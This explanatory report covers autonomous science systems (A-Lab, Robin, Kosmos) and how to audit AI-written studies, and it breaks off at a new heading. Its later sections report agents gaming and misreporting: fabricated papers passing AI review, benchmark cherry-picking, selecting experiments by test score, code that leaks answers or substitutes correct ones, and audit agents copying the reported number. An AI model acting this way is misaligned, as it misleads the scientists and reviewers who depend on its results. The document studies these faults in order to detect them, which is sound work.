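Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried the slurry and heated it for four hours. They ground the product and put it in an X-ray instrument for eight minutes. If the target made up half or less of the product, an algorithm used the reactions observed so far to search for a better recipe.

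This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. The first recipes produced two intermediate compounds that would release very little energy by turning into the target, so the reaction stalled. The algorithm switched to a different combination of ingredients, which formed an intermediate that would release nearly ten times as much energy in turning into the target. The final product was 75% target compound.

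Chemistry World (2024) gives the original claim as 41 successes out of 58, or 71%. In seven of the 41, the target was less than half of the product. The team made two more targets after people reground or reheated the samples.

### What a diffraction pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal form regular layers. X-rays reflecting off parallel layers reinforce one another at some angles and cancel out at others, so a detector records a series of peaks. The position of each peak depends on the distance between layers, and its height depends on the types and positions of the atoms. If a powder contains several compounds, their peaks overlap.

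To interpret the pattern, an analyst proposes a list of compounds that might be in the powder. Software calculates the pattern they would produce, then adjusts details such as the amount of each compound and the size of its crystal's repeating unit until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the proposed list is possible, but a different list may fit just as well.

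The A-Lab used a neural network to propose the compounds. It ran 100 slightly different versions of the network, took the most common answer, and used the share of votes as a measure of confidence. A second program did the refinement and, according to the supplement to Szymanski and colleagues' paper, was trained on eight patterns, all from samples of the same lithium manganese oxide. People stepped in when the automatic fit was poor.

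### Ordered and disordered crystals

A crystal with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom can be ordered, with nickel always in the same one of every four metal positions, or disordered, with the two metals scattered at random over all four. Real samples are often disordered, especially when the atoms have similar sizes and charges. The Materials Project lists only ordered versions, because its calculations cannot put three-quarters of a magnesium atom in one position.

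One of the disputed compounds, Mg₃NiO₄, has exactly this ratio. Its ordered and disordered versions should give visibly different patterns. Layers a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ at an angle θ that satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ

In the ordered crystal, layers of magnesium alternate with layers that are half magnesium and half nickel, so the arrangement repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the commonly used X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, sin θ is 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183, and θ is about 10.6°. Instruments report twice this angle, so the ordered crystal should produce a peak near 21.1°.

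In the disordered crystal, all of these layers have the same average composition, so the repeat distance is only 2.10 ångströms. The first peak from these layers therefore appears near 43°, and the peak at 21.1° is missing.

It is also missing from the A-Lab's measurements, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The A-Lab paper claimed that the lab had made the ordered compound, but its team had fitted a disordered structure to the data.

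The size of the repeating unit shows what the sample probably was. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and mixtures of the two fall in between, roughly in proportion to their nickel content. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. Mg₃NiO₄ should be at 25%. The sample therefore had the right composition but not the predicted arrangement, and chemists have studied disordered mixtures of these oxides for decades. (It was also one of the two targets that needed human help.)

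Other cases are harder to settle. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering adds no new peaks and only slightly changes the heights of existing ones. In a lead compound containing tin and antimony, the ordered and disordered forms have almost identical patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would produce a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

### The reanalysis

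Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts on social media soon after the A-Lab paper appeared. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then worked with Leeman and others on a full analysis of all 43 claimed materials, including the two that had needed human help. The table covers the 36 for which the A-Lab team had reported that the target made up more than half of the product. Many of these had more than one problem.

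| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was right but already known | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues found significant problems with 42 of the 43 materials. They accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three compounds as predicted, or 5% of the 58 targets. Other scientists had already reported all three, so the critics concluded that the laboratory had discovered nothing new.

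One of the three, CaFe₂P₂O₉, was a good prediction. It is the phosphate whose recipe the algorithm had improved, and it was the only material without significant problems. Mineralogists described it as a new natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

For the other materials, part of the critics' argument is that chemists already know a huge number of compounds, so anyone claiming a new one should show that it explains the data better than known compounds do. The A-Lab team had mostly looked for confirmation of its targets. For the tin and antimony compound, Leeman and colleagues got a good fit using a known disordered compound and some tin oxide.

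This does not prove that the ordered compound was absent. Leeman and colleagues did not refit every sample, and they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs. They say that others could improve on their fits. But the missing peak for Mg₃NiO₄ does not depend on a precise fit. Where the two versions give nearly the same pattern, the A-Lab had no basis for claiming the new one.

### The reply and the correction

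Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided more data and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

In the January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues went further, saying that by "novel" they had meant materials new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. That is an odd reading of the original title, which referred to the "accelerated synthesis of novel materials" and now refers to "inorganic materials" instead.

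The team also refitted the patterns by hand, and *Nature* had reviewers assess the results. They confirmed 36 of the laboratory's 40 remaining claims and judged the other four inconclusive. They removed one compound altogether because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. The official success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 materials as in the table above.)

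Szymanski and colleagues count 36 successes, while Leeman and colleagues count three. Much of the gap comes from how they treat disorder. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition, while Leeman and colleagues do not. The first rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a material with a given composition. It is too loose for testing a prediction, because disorder can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. It also cannot support a claim of novelty when the disordered version is already known.

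Some disagreement remains about what was in the powders. The A-Lab team says none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, whereas the critics had explained several of the samples using only known compounds. The team's new analysis used the original measurements and had outside review, so it is probably the better guide to which compositions were present. But it does not restore the claim of discovery, because the corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 38 of the 42 targets that the team made or may have made.

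### What worked and what failed

The robotic work was reliable. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days. Over a year and a half it processed 2,455 samples, with faults in about 3.9% of operations. Most were mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick something up, and the lab lost about 0.5% of the samples to broken crucibles. People still refilled the powders, cleaned sample holders and fixed faults, but did not have to carry out each experiment.

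If the manual recheck is right, the target, in the team's broad sense, was present in 90% of the cases where the automatic identification reported it. This could be enough for the algorithm to track whether a recipe is improving, but it was not enough to establish how the atoms were arranged or what else was in the powder.

A single fit score is a poor test of whether a proposed structure is correct. Leeman and colleagues explain that a small missing peak may rule out the structure yet barely change the score. A slightly wrong peak shape can change the score just as much but matter very little.

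The team misjudged which compounds were new before the robots had mixed anything. It treated a compound as new if the Materials Project listed it and the ICSD did not. But the Materials Project has no disordered compounds, and the ICSD does not contain every known compound, so an ordered version of a familiar material could pass as new. Better X-ray analysis might have exposed the mistake afterwards, but the list of targets would still have been wrong.

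### Identification since the dispute

The A-Lab group has since developed software that looks for competing explanations, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). The software starts with a list of known compounds that contain the right elements. It fits likely candidates to the pattern, then tries adding a second compound to each, then a third, up to a default limit of five, stopping earlier if the fit no longer improves by at least 2%. Fitting every combination would take too long, so the software first rules out unlikely candidates with a quick comparison of peaks.

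Dara then reports all combinations that fit well, ranked by quality, and groups compounds whose patterns are nearly the same. If a laboratory appears to have made a new mixed compound, Dara can show whether a blend of two known compounds would explain the pattern equally well. When several explanations remain, it leaves the choice to an expert or to further measurements. This addresses one of the critics' main complaints, though the software can only suggest structures on its list.

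Other tools attach probabilities to their answers. CrystalShift, described by Fei and colleagues, fits different combinations of compounds and estimates how likely each combination is. These estimates help identify which samples need a closer look. But the A-Lab's original software also had a confidence score, and a vote among 100 networks measures only how consistently they pick the same answer from the compounds they were trained to recognize. If the real compound isn't one of those, all the networks can give the same wrong answer.

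Accuracy on simulated data can also overstate how well a system works on real data. One recent neural network, trained on about 700,000 simulated patterns, identified single compounds with 98.5% accuracy when it was given the elements present. Its accuracy on patterns from real experiments was 80%.

Measuring the elements in a sample would help, and Fei and colleagues designed Dara so that laboratories could later combine it with such measurements. But many of the measurement techniques average over the whole sample, so a mixture of two known compounds can look like one new compound. Chemists therefore usually try to make a nearly pure sample before claiming a discovery, a much higher standard than the A-Lab's threshold of 50%. Even a pure sample with the right elements could be either ordered or disordered.

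In June 2026, Sisson reported in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher and has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. People decide what to investigate and still have to verify and interpret the results. Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory might be no faster than an ordinary one if every sample had to wait for an expert. A ranked list of possible fits should shorten that wait, because the expert can start by comparing a few explanations instead of searching for them.

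## Analysing data and drawing conclusions

The A-Lab's robots made and measured their samples reliably, but the dispute was about what the measurements meant. Any agent that analyses data can have the same problem. It has to calculate a result correctly, such as how much a drug changed cells, and then judge what the result means, such as whether the drug might treat a disease. Robin and Kosmos, two systems from overlapping teams, show how differently agents can perform on these two tasks.

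### Robin's search for eye drugs

FutureHouse built Robin to find new uses for existing drugs. Its first project was dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss with few treatments. Robin combines three agents, which Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe. Crow and Falcon, both based on PaperQA2, write short and long literature reviews, and Finch analyses data. The project went like this:

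1. People entered the name of the disease. Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms behind it, each with a way to test drugs on cells.
2. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The winner concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that swallows and breaks down waste from the retina. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more.
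3. After a review of about 400 more papers, Robin suggested 30 drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the language model ranked them.
4. Scientists tested the top five on human RPE cells. They added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, then measured the glow three hours later.
5. Finch analysed the measurements. The best candidate was Y-27632, a research compound that nearly doubled the swallowing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Put the Lab in the Loop*.
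6. Robin used the results to suggest more drugs, and the scientists tested ten. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

Robin also recommended a follow-up experiment to see which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, tripled. This is interesting because a related gene, ABCA4, is linked to macular degeneration. But the experiment cannot show that ABCA1 helps the cells swallow more. Ghareeb and colleagues add that any treatment that increases swallowing might have the same effect on the genes.

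The idea was new but had close precedents. Other researchers had suggested drugs of this type for the wet form of the disease, and one paper in Robin's search had already reported that Y-27632 helps sluggish RPE cells. The *Nature* version of the study (May 2026) adds a less obvious candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues say in an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. The team has not tested any of these drugs on patients with the disease.

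### Two answers from one experiment

Finch's analysis in the 2025 preprint found that ripasudil increased swallowing by a factor of 7.5. A person who analysed the same data got a factor of 1.75. The *Nature* version gives Finch's figure as 1.89, much closer to the human one.

The preprint does not explain the gap. The human analyst subtracted the background glow, but this made little difference. Another possible cause is gating, in which the analyst draws boundaries on a plot to separate live single cells from dead cells, clumps and debris. Different boundaries can give different averages.

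Both analyses show that ripasudil had an effect, so either would justify further tests. The size of the effect matters more when comparing drugs, but unequal doses also weakened that comparison. The team used the highest dose it found in the literature for each drug, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and only 20 for Y-27632. Ripasudil's better result may therefore come partly from the larger dose. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

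Finch can also give different answers when it analyses the same data twice with the same prompt. Robin can therefore launch ten separate analyses and combine them. For the gene experiment, the team combined eight analyses and looked for genes that more than half of them had flagged.

This works well against random mistakes. If each of ten runs had an independent 20% chance of reaching the wrong answer, the chance of six or more being wrong would be about 0.6%. But like the A-Lab's 100 networks, the runs can all make the same mistake, for instance if the prompt they share recommends an unsuitable test.

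### What people contributed

Rodriques and colleagues write that people ran the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The preprint describes a larger human role.

| Step | What people did |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Chose the disease |
| Ranking drugs | Compared pairs of proposals, which another model used to write the judge's instructions |
| Choosing what to test | Reviewed the ranked list, picked the top candidates and set the doses |
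| Running the experiment | Did all the bench work, and used beads instead of the retinal material that Robin had suggested |
| Analysing the data | Chose the type of analysis, wrote Finch's prompt and prepared the raw gene sequences |
| Checking | Repeated the main analyses themselves |
| Stopping | Decided when a candidate was good enough |

The prompt for the cell experiment specified which control sample Finch should use when drawing the boundaries, how it should handle differences between plates, and which statistical test it should consider. These are scientific decisions, because they help determine what counts as an effect. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Finch relies heavily on prompts from experts to produce reliable results.

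Finch's test scores suggest why. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* reports that Finch scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks but only 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks, which more often require multi-step reasoning about mechanisms.

### How much time Robin saved

Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports the *Nature* paper's estimate that Robin cut the "cognitive labour" of one discovery cycle from 872–937 human hours to under two. That is a more than 400-fold reduction, but the figure for human hours is itself an estimate.

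Much of the time saved seems to be reading time. ITIF reports an estimate that a person would need 540 hours, or nearly an hour per paper, to process the 551 papers that Robin analysed in about 30 minutes. Kosmos's developers assume that an expert needs only 15 minutes per paper. At that speed, the reading would take 138 hours, the total would fall to between 470 and 535 hours, and the saving would be roughly 235- to 270-fold.

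A claim of a 200-fold or 400-fold time saving compares Robin's running time with an estimate of how long people would spend reading and thinking. It leaves out the laboratory work, which Robin did not speed up. The cells alone needed seven days to mature after filling their wells. The whole project, including building Robin, took two and a half months.

### How Kosmos works

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, analyses existing data and does no laboratory work. A scientist provides a dataset and a written objective. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten tasks, in which agents either write and run analysis code or search the literature. It adds summaries of their findings to a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks.

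The record lets the agents build on one another's work without each reading all of it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 166 data-analysis tasks, 36 literature tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. A run lasts up to 12 hours and ends with three or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

Scientists cannot intervene during a run, but they can shape it heavily beforehand. In a diabetes project, the written objective given to Kosmos included an instruction to rank genetic variants and listed nearly all the ingredients of the score it used to rank them. Mitchener and colleagues nevertheless say that Kosmos devised the score "without explicit instruction".

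People may also shape the output afterwards. In an Alzheimer's project that used Kosmos, they preferred the report from cycle 8 to the one from cycle 35. They rewrote the titles and summaries in the cycle 8 report, and Kosmos then produced a final report from their versions and all 35 cycles of analysis.

### Calculation and interpretation

Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers Kosmos cited. The counts in brackets are inferred from the percentages.

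| Type of statement | How experts checked it | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce it with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the results | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All statements | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for such statements could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between interpretation and data analysis.

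The experts judged each interpretation on the assumption that the results behind it were correct, so the 57.9% doesn't account for errors in the calculations. If a conclusion depends on one calculation and one interpretation, and errors in the two are independent, both would be right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495).

One rejected interpretation came from a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice. Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that the researchers had kept warm. The difference was statistically significant, and Kosmos interpreted it as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The expert replied that one percentage point might be too little to matter. Untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ clearly from either group. Kosmos's conclusion therefore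 would not follow from the percentages even if they were exactly right.

Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. A statistically significant result would be unusual if there were no real effect, but the effect can still be too small to matter or have a different explanation from the one proposed.

In a heart-disease project, Kosmos's calculation again held up much better than its explanation. Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins that might influence scarring of the heart, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant affects one of these proteins by disrupting a particular binding site, but current databases predict no such site at that position.

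The diabetes project has a subtler problem, which Mitchener and colleagues do not mention. Kosmos's score gave a variant an extra point for support from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that shows where proteins attach to DNA. The highest-scoring variants had ChIP-seq support 3.3 times as often as the lowest-scoring ones, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the ranking works. But because the score rewards that support, high scorers would tend to have it more often even if the ranking were otherwise useless.

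### When "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Kosmos also misread a null result in the brain-cooling study. Cells can make nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from scratch or by recycling old material. Several nucleotides had increased in the cooled mice, and Kosmos tried to identify the route responsible by looking for correlations between the nucleotides and the raw materials for making them from scratch. It found no strong correlations and ruled out production from scratch.

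The dataset covered only 17 mice. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose the measured correlation across all 17 mice is 0.3. The p-value is about 0.24, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not significant. A 95% confidence interval shows which true correlations are reasonably compatible with the data:

1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical: ½ ln(1.3/0.7) = 0.310.
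2. Calculate the standard error: 1/√(17 − 3) = 0.267.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction: 0.310 ± 0.524, or −0.214 to 0.833.
4. Convert back to correlations: −0.21 to 0.68.

The data don't show whether there is a relationship, because the interval includes both 0 (no relationship) and 0.68 (a strong one).

Even a measured correlation of 0 would leave an interval from −0.48 to 0.48. To rule out true correlations of 0.3 or more, the researchers would need about 44 mice and a measured correlation of 0. Someone reviewing an agent's null result should therefore decide how large an effect would matter and check whether the interval excludes it.

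Even with more mice, the data would have shown only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it. A substance's level can stay steady while cells make it and use it up quickly. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Kosmos's overall conclusion, that recycling had increased, still matched that of the scientists who collected the data.

Kosmos made the opposite mistake when it compared measurements of neurons from eight datasets. After rescaling, the distributions were nearly identical, but a statistical test found a significant difference. Sample size may be the reason. With 10,000 neurons in each of two samples, this test can detect a gap of about 2 percentage points between the cumulative curves, which may be too small to matter. With 100 in each, the gap would have to be about 19 points, so the test could miss an important effect.

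Language models may also tend to overlook the possibility that there is no effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a test in which 26 models proposed hypotheses based on recent papers, and the papers' authors judged those hypotheses. No model proposed a null hypothesis unprompted, while human scientists did so more readily. Claims of null results also fell sharply in published papers after ChatGPT's release, though the timing alone does not prove that AI caused the fall.

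### What a Kosmos run is worth

Seven academic groups estimated that the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.1 months on average. They also reported that the number of valuable findings grew with the number of cycles. These are informed opinions, but several of the evaluators are coauthors of the paper.

Kosmos's developers calculate that its work would take a scientist 4.1 months. They allow two hours for each of the 166 analyses and 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers, about 707 hours in all. This assumes that a scientist would do every analysis and read every paper, when an experienced one would probably skip many of them. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* says that the system "often goes down rabbit holes" or pursues significant but scientifically irrelevant findings, and the developers' total includes the time a scientist would spend on these too.

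Neither estimate subtracts the time it takes people to check the output. Each of the three or four reports contains about 25 claims, so a run produces 75 to 100. If 79.4% are accurate, 15 to 21 are wrong, and the reports don't mark which ones. The links to code and papers make checking easier, but Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

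### Checks on new data and by other groups

*When AI Does Science* (2025), an independent audit, examined three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology, and two failed. The audit compared Kosmos's results with those from randomly chosen genes. Suppose Kosmos finds ten genes whose activity predicts how patients respond to radiation. If 300 out of 1,000 random sets of ten genes predict the response equally well, Kosmos's ten are probably nothing special and may only reflect a pattern found in much of the data.

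Kosmos's developers also checked some of its findings. In one project, Kosmos found that a family of genes called flippases becomes less active with age in mouse neurons from a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. It proposed that this decline marks the neurons for removal by immune cells. The developers found the same changes in gene activity, though smaller, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human brain data. They also had the data-analysis agent test the claim five more times on the original data. This is much weaker evidence, because repeating an analysis on the same data can reveal an unstable calculation but can't show whether the finding holds in other animals. Neither check shows that immune cells remove the neurons.

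Another system, *OpenScientist*, correctly rejected its own prediction when the data contradicted it. Its developers tested it on two real datasets about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that can develop through two earlier conditions. OpenScientist had predicted that gene activity would change most between those two conditions. In both datasets, more genes changed between healthy people and those with the earliest condition than between the two conditions (615 against 268 in one dataset, and 112 against 27 in the other).

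The developers call this a "genuine biological insight", which may go too far. The number of genes that pass a significance test depends on the number of patients and the quality of the data, as well as on biology. For the same transition, 615 genes passed in one dataset and 112 in the other. Before concluding that the first step towards the disease is the largest, a researcher would need to compare how large the changes are in groups with similar numbers of patients.

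Another useful check is to analyse the same data in several reasonable ways and see whether the conclusion holds. The Center for Open Science is developing a benchmark for this kind of robustness, according to its *Benchmarking LLM agents on scientific tasks introducing ReplicatorBench*. The two figures for ripasudil, 7.5-fold and 1.75-fold, show why a single analysis may not be enough.

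## Checking a finished AI-written study

An agent can produce a polished paper whether or not the work behind it is sound. Anyone who has to judge one should ask for the code, logs and output files as well as the manuscript, then work through five questions in this order:

| Question | How to answer it | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sources exist and support the claims? | Open the cited papers and find the relevant passages | Invented references; real papers that do not support the sentence |
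| Do the numbers match the output files? | Trace each main number to the run that produced it | Invented numbers; real numbers from the wrong experiment |
| Does the code do what the text says? | Read the code beside the method section, then run it | Methods that differ from their description; leaked answers; results typed into the program |
| Do the compared conditions differ at all? | Compare their settings, logs and raw outputs | Changes that never took effect; technical faults mistaken for findings |
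| Does the conclusion follow? | Assume the numbers are right and ask what they show | Null results read as proof of no effect; overstated explanations |

This order saves work because looking up a reference takes minutes, while rerunning an experiment can take days. Debating an interpretation is also of little use if the number behind it came from a different experiment. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a similar audit that reruns the submitted program, looks for violations of the task rules, checks the references and compares the described method with the code. Readers still have to judge the conclusion themselves.

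### What reviewers miss when they see only the text

In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments, and three AI reviewers scored them from the text alone. With the most successful writing strategy, 67% of the fabricated papers scored above a cut-off that matched a real conference's acceptance rate, and 82% scored above a slightly lower cut-off.

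The AI reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. o3 raised the most integrity concerns, but still gave accepting scores to 26–52% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the strategy. When Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to look for fabrication, they raised more warnings but also recommended acceptance more often. The reviewers were 2025 models. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the 82% figure applies to AI reviewers, not conference decisions.

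Logs and code make faults much easier to find. The researchers behind *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four faults:

- Poor benchmark choice: testing a method on data that make it look good.
- Data leakage: letting a program learn from the test answers.
- Metric misuse: reporting only the measures that favour the method.
- Post-hoc selection: trying several versions on the test data and reporting the best.

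They found no data leakage of the kind they had defined and no sign of deliberate metric misuse, but they did find clear evidence of the other two faults. The AI Scientist-v2 chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest level when it could see the best published score for each one, compared with 18% when it could not.

To test for post-hoc selection, meaning choosing experiments by their test scores, the researchers gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Before the change, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the best candidate 82% of the time and never picked the worst. Afterwards, it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, evidently because of its high test score. Selecting by test score makes the reported score too optimistic.

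The researchers then had a language model look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% when it also had the logs and code. For data leakage, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2026 version of the study with overall figures of 53.7% and 81.5%.

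The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, so naturally occurring ones may be harder or easier to detect. Even with all the files, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 10 out of 100 projects had a fault, it would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, so someone would still have to check each flagged project.

### Agents that checked one another

Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall, Markus Buehler and others reported the largest test of agents as checkers in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint published in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes its design and results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were supposed to leave all coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents wrote 936 studies,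 mostly experiments on fairly small language models, and released the code and data for each.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI agents as editors and referees. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The objection would therefore barely have helped an editor tell whether the referee had read a broken draft or a corrected one.

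A guest editor learned much more from the referees' comments by turning 276 criticisms into scripts and running them on the deposited data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

The referees' criticisms were therefore useful, but their severity ratings were only roughly accurate. About half of the criticisms rated major did not overturn the main conclusion, while a fifth of those rated minor did. The two tests measured different things, and 16 pairs of drafts is a small sample, but the results together suggest using a text-only reviewer to propose faults and then running a script to check which ones affect the conclusion.

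Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents built on the same model families shared blind spots. Different models can also miss the same things. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the combined reviews of eight models from different families missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified.

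### Sources

A search by title will expose most invented references. Comparing the authors, year and identifier with the real record can catch others, because an agent can attach a working identifier to a description of a paper that does not exist. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for requires reading it. If time is short, the citations used to support the study's claim to be new are a good place to start.

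Opening the cited papers seems to help most in fields that models know less well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors of several kinds in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. In astrophysics, a reviewing system that was required to retrieve the cited papers caught far more citation errors than any of the other eleven. In machine learning, it did about as well as the best single language model, probably because the models already knew that literature.

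### Numbers

Searching the output files for each number in the study catches numbers that the agent made up, but usually misses real numbers that the study reports as something else.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the papers from *Into the Unknown*, the test in which nine agents attempted 15 open problems. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers.

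In one paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. It is therefore more useful to trace the number to the run that produced it than to search the files for a matching value.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to answer this question without using a language model:

1. It finds every place in the result files where the number appears, allowing for rounding.
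2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in each file, and gives the best match a score.
3. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these include 0.4573 and 0.4593.
4. It certifies the original number only if the match is good enough and scores higher than all ten alternatives.

People agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they checked. But the program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable when a person checked. A number the program doesn't certify needs further checking, but that isn't evidence that the agent invented it. A language model given the same task recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

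The same study raises doubt about the earlier finding that only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in *Into the Unknown*. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of them in a different setup, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. Both models ranked the groups of agents by developer in the same order, so the comparison between developers is more trustworthy than the pass rate.

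Agents can do this kind of check well when the records are good. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Agents that recomputed headline findings from those files reproduced every claim they tested.

A reader who has only the manuscript can still do some screening. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes software that detects fabricated tables by finding mismatches between a table's text and its numbers. The software performs worse on tables from AI models it was not developed on, and its developers intend it only to select papers for a person to examine.

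### Code

A number can match the files perfectly even though the code did something other than what the paper describes. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, the journal's referee panel stopped working for a while because its credit had run out, so the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
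- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent had checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrawn it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Rerunning the code is not enough to catch such errors, because a flawed program will usually produce the same flawed result again. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 96 agent-written reports and their code, and found that the two did not match in 28 cases. The most common problems were methods that differed substantially from the description (10 cases) and leaked test data or answers (7 cases). The reported numbers were reproduced in 33 of the 96 cases, but in 8 of those 33 the code did not do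 what the text said.

In one of the 28, the report credited an improvement to one way of adding information to the data, but the program used a different technique. Someone who reran the program might have reproduced the result and still misunderstood why the method worked.

Often nobody can do the check. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects and had to drop 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In another project, they got a score of 30.66 instead of 32.24, but the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. They recorded the check as blocked because the missing model could explain the gap.

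Automated checkers also make mistakes. Judging by the accuracy and detection rate Shen and colleagues report, their software found 23 of the 28 mismatches when it read the code, but also flagged 16 projects that had none. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) warns that errors in an audit can lead people to reject correct results. It also describes a test in which agents lacked the materials to reproduce a result and sometimes gave the number from the paper they were checking instead. A reader who uses an agent for this step can guard against this by asking for the log of the new run or by withholding the reported results from the agent.

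### Conditions

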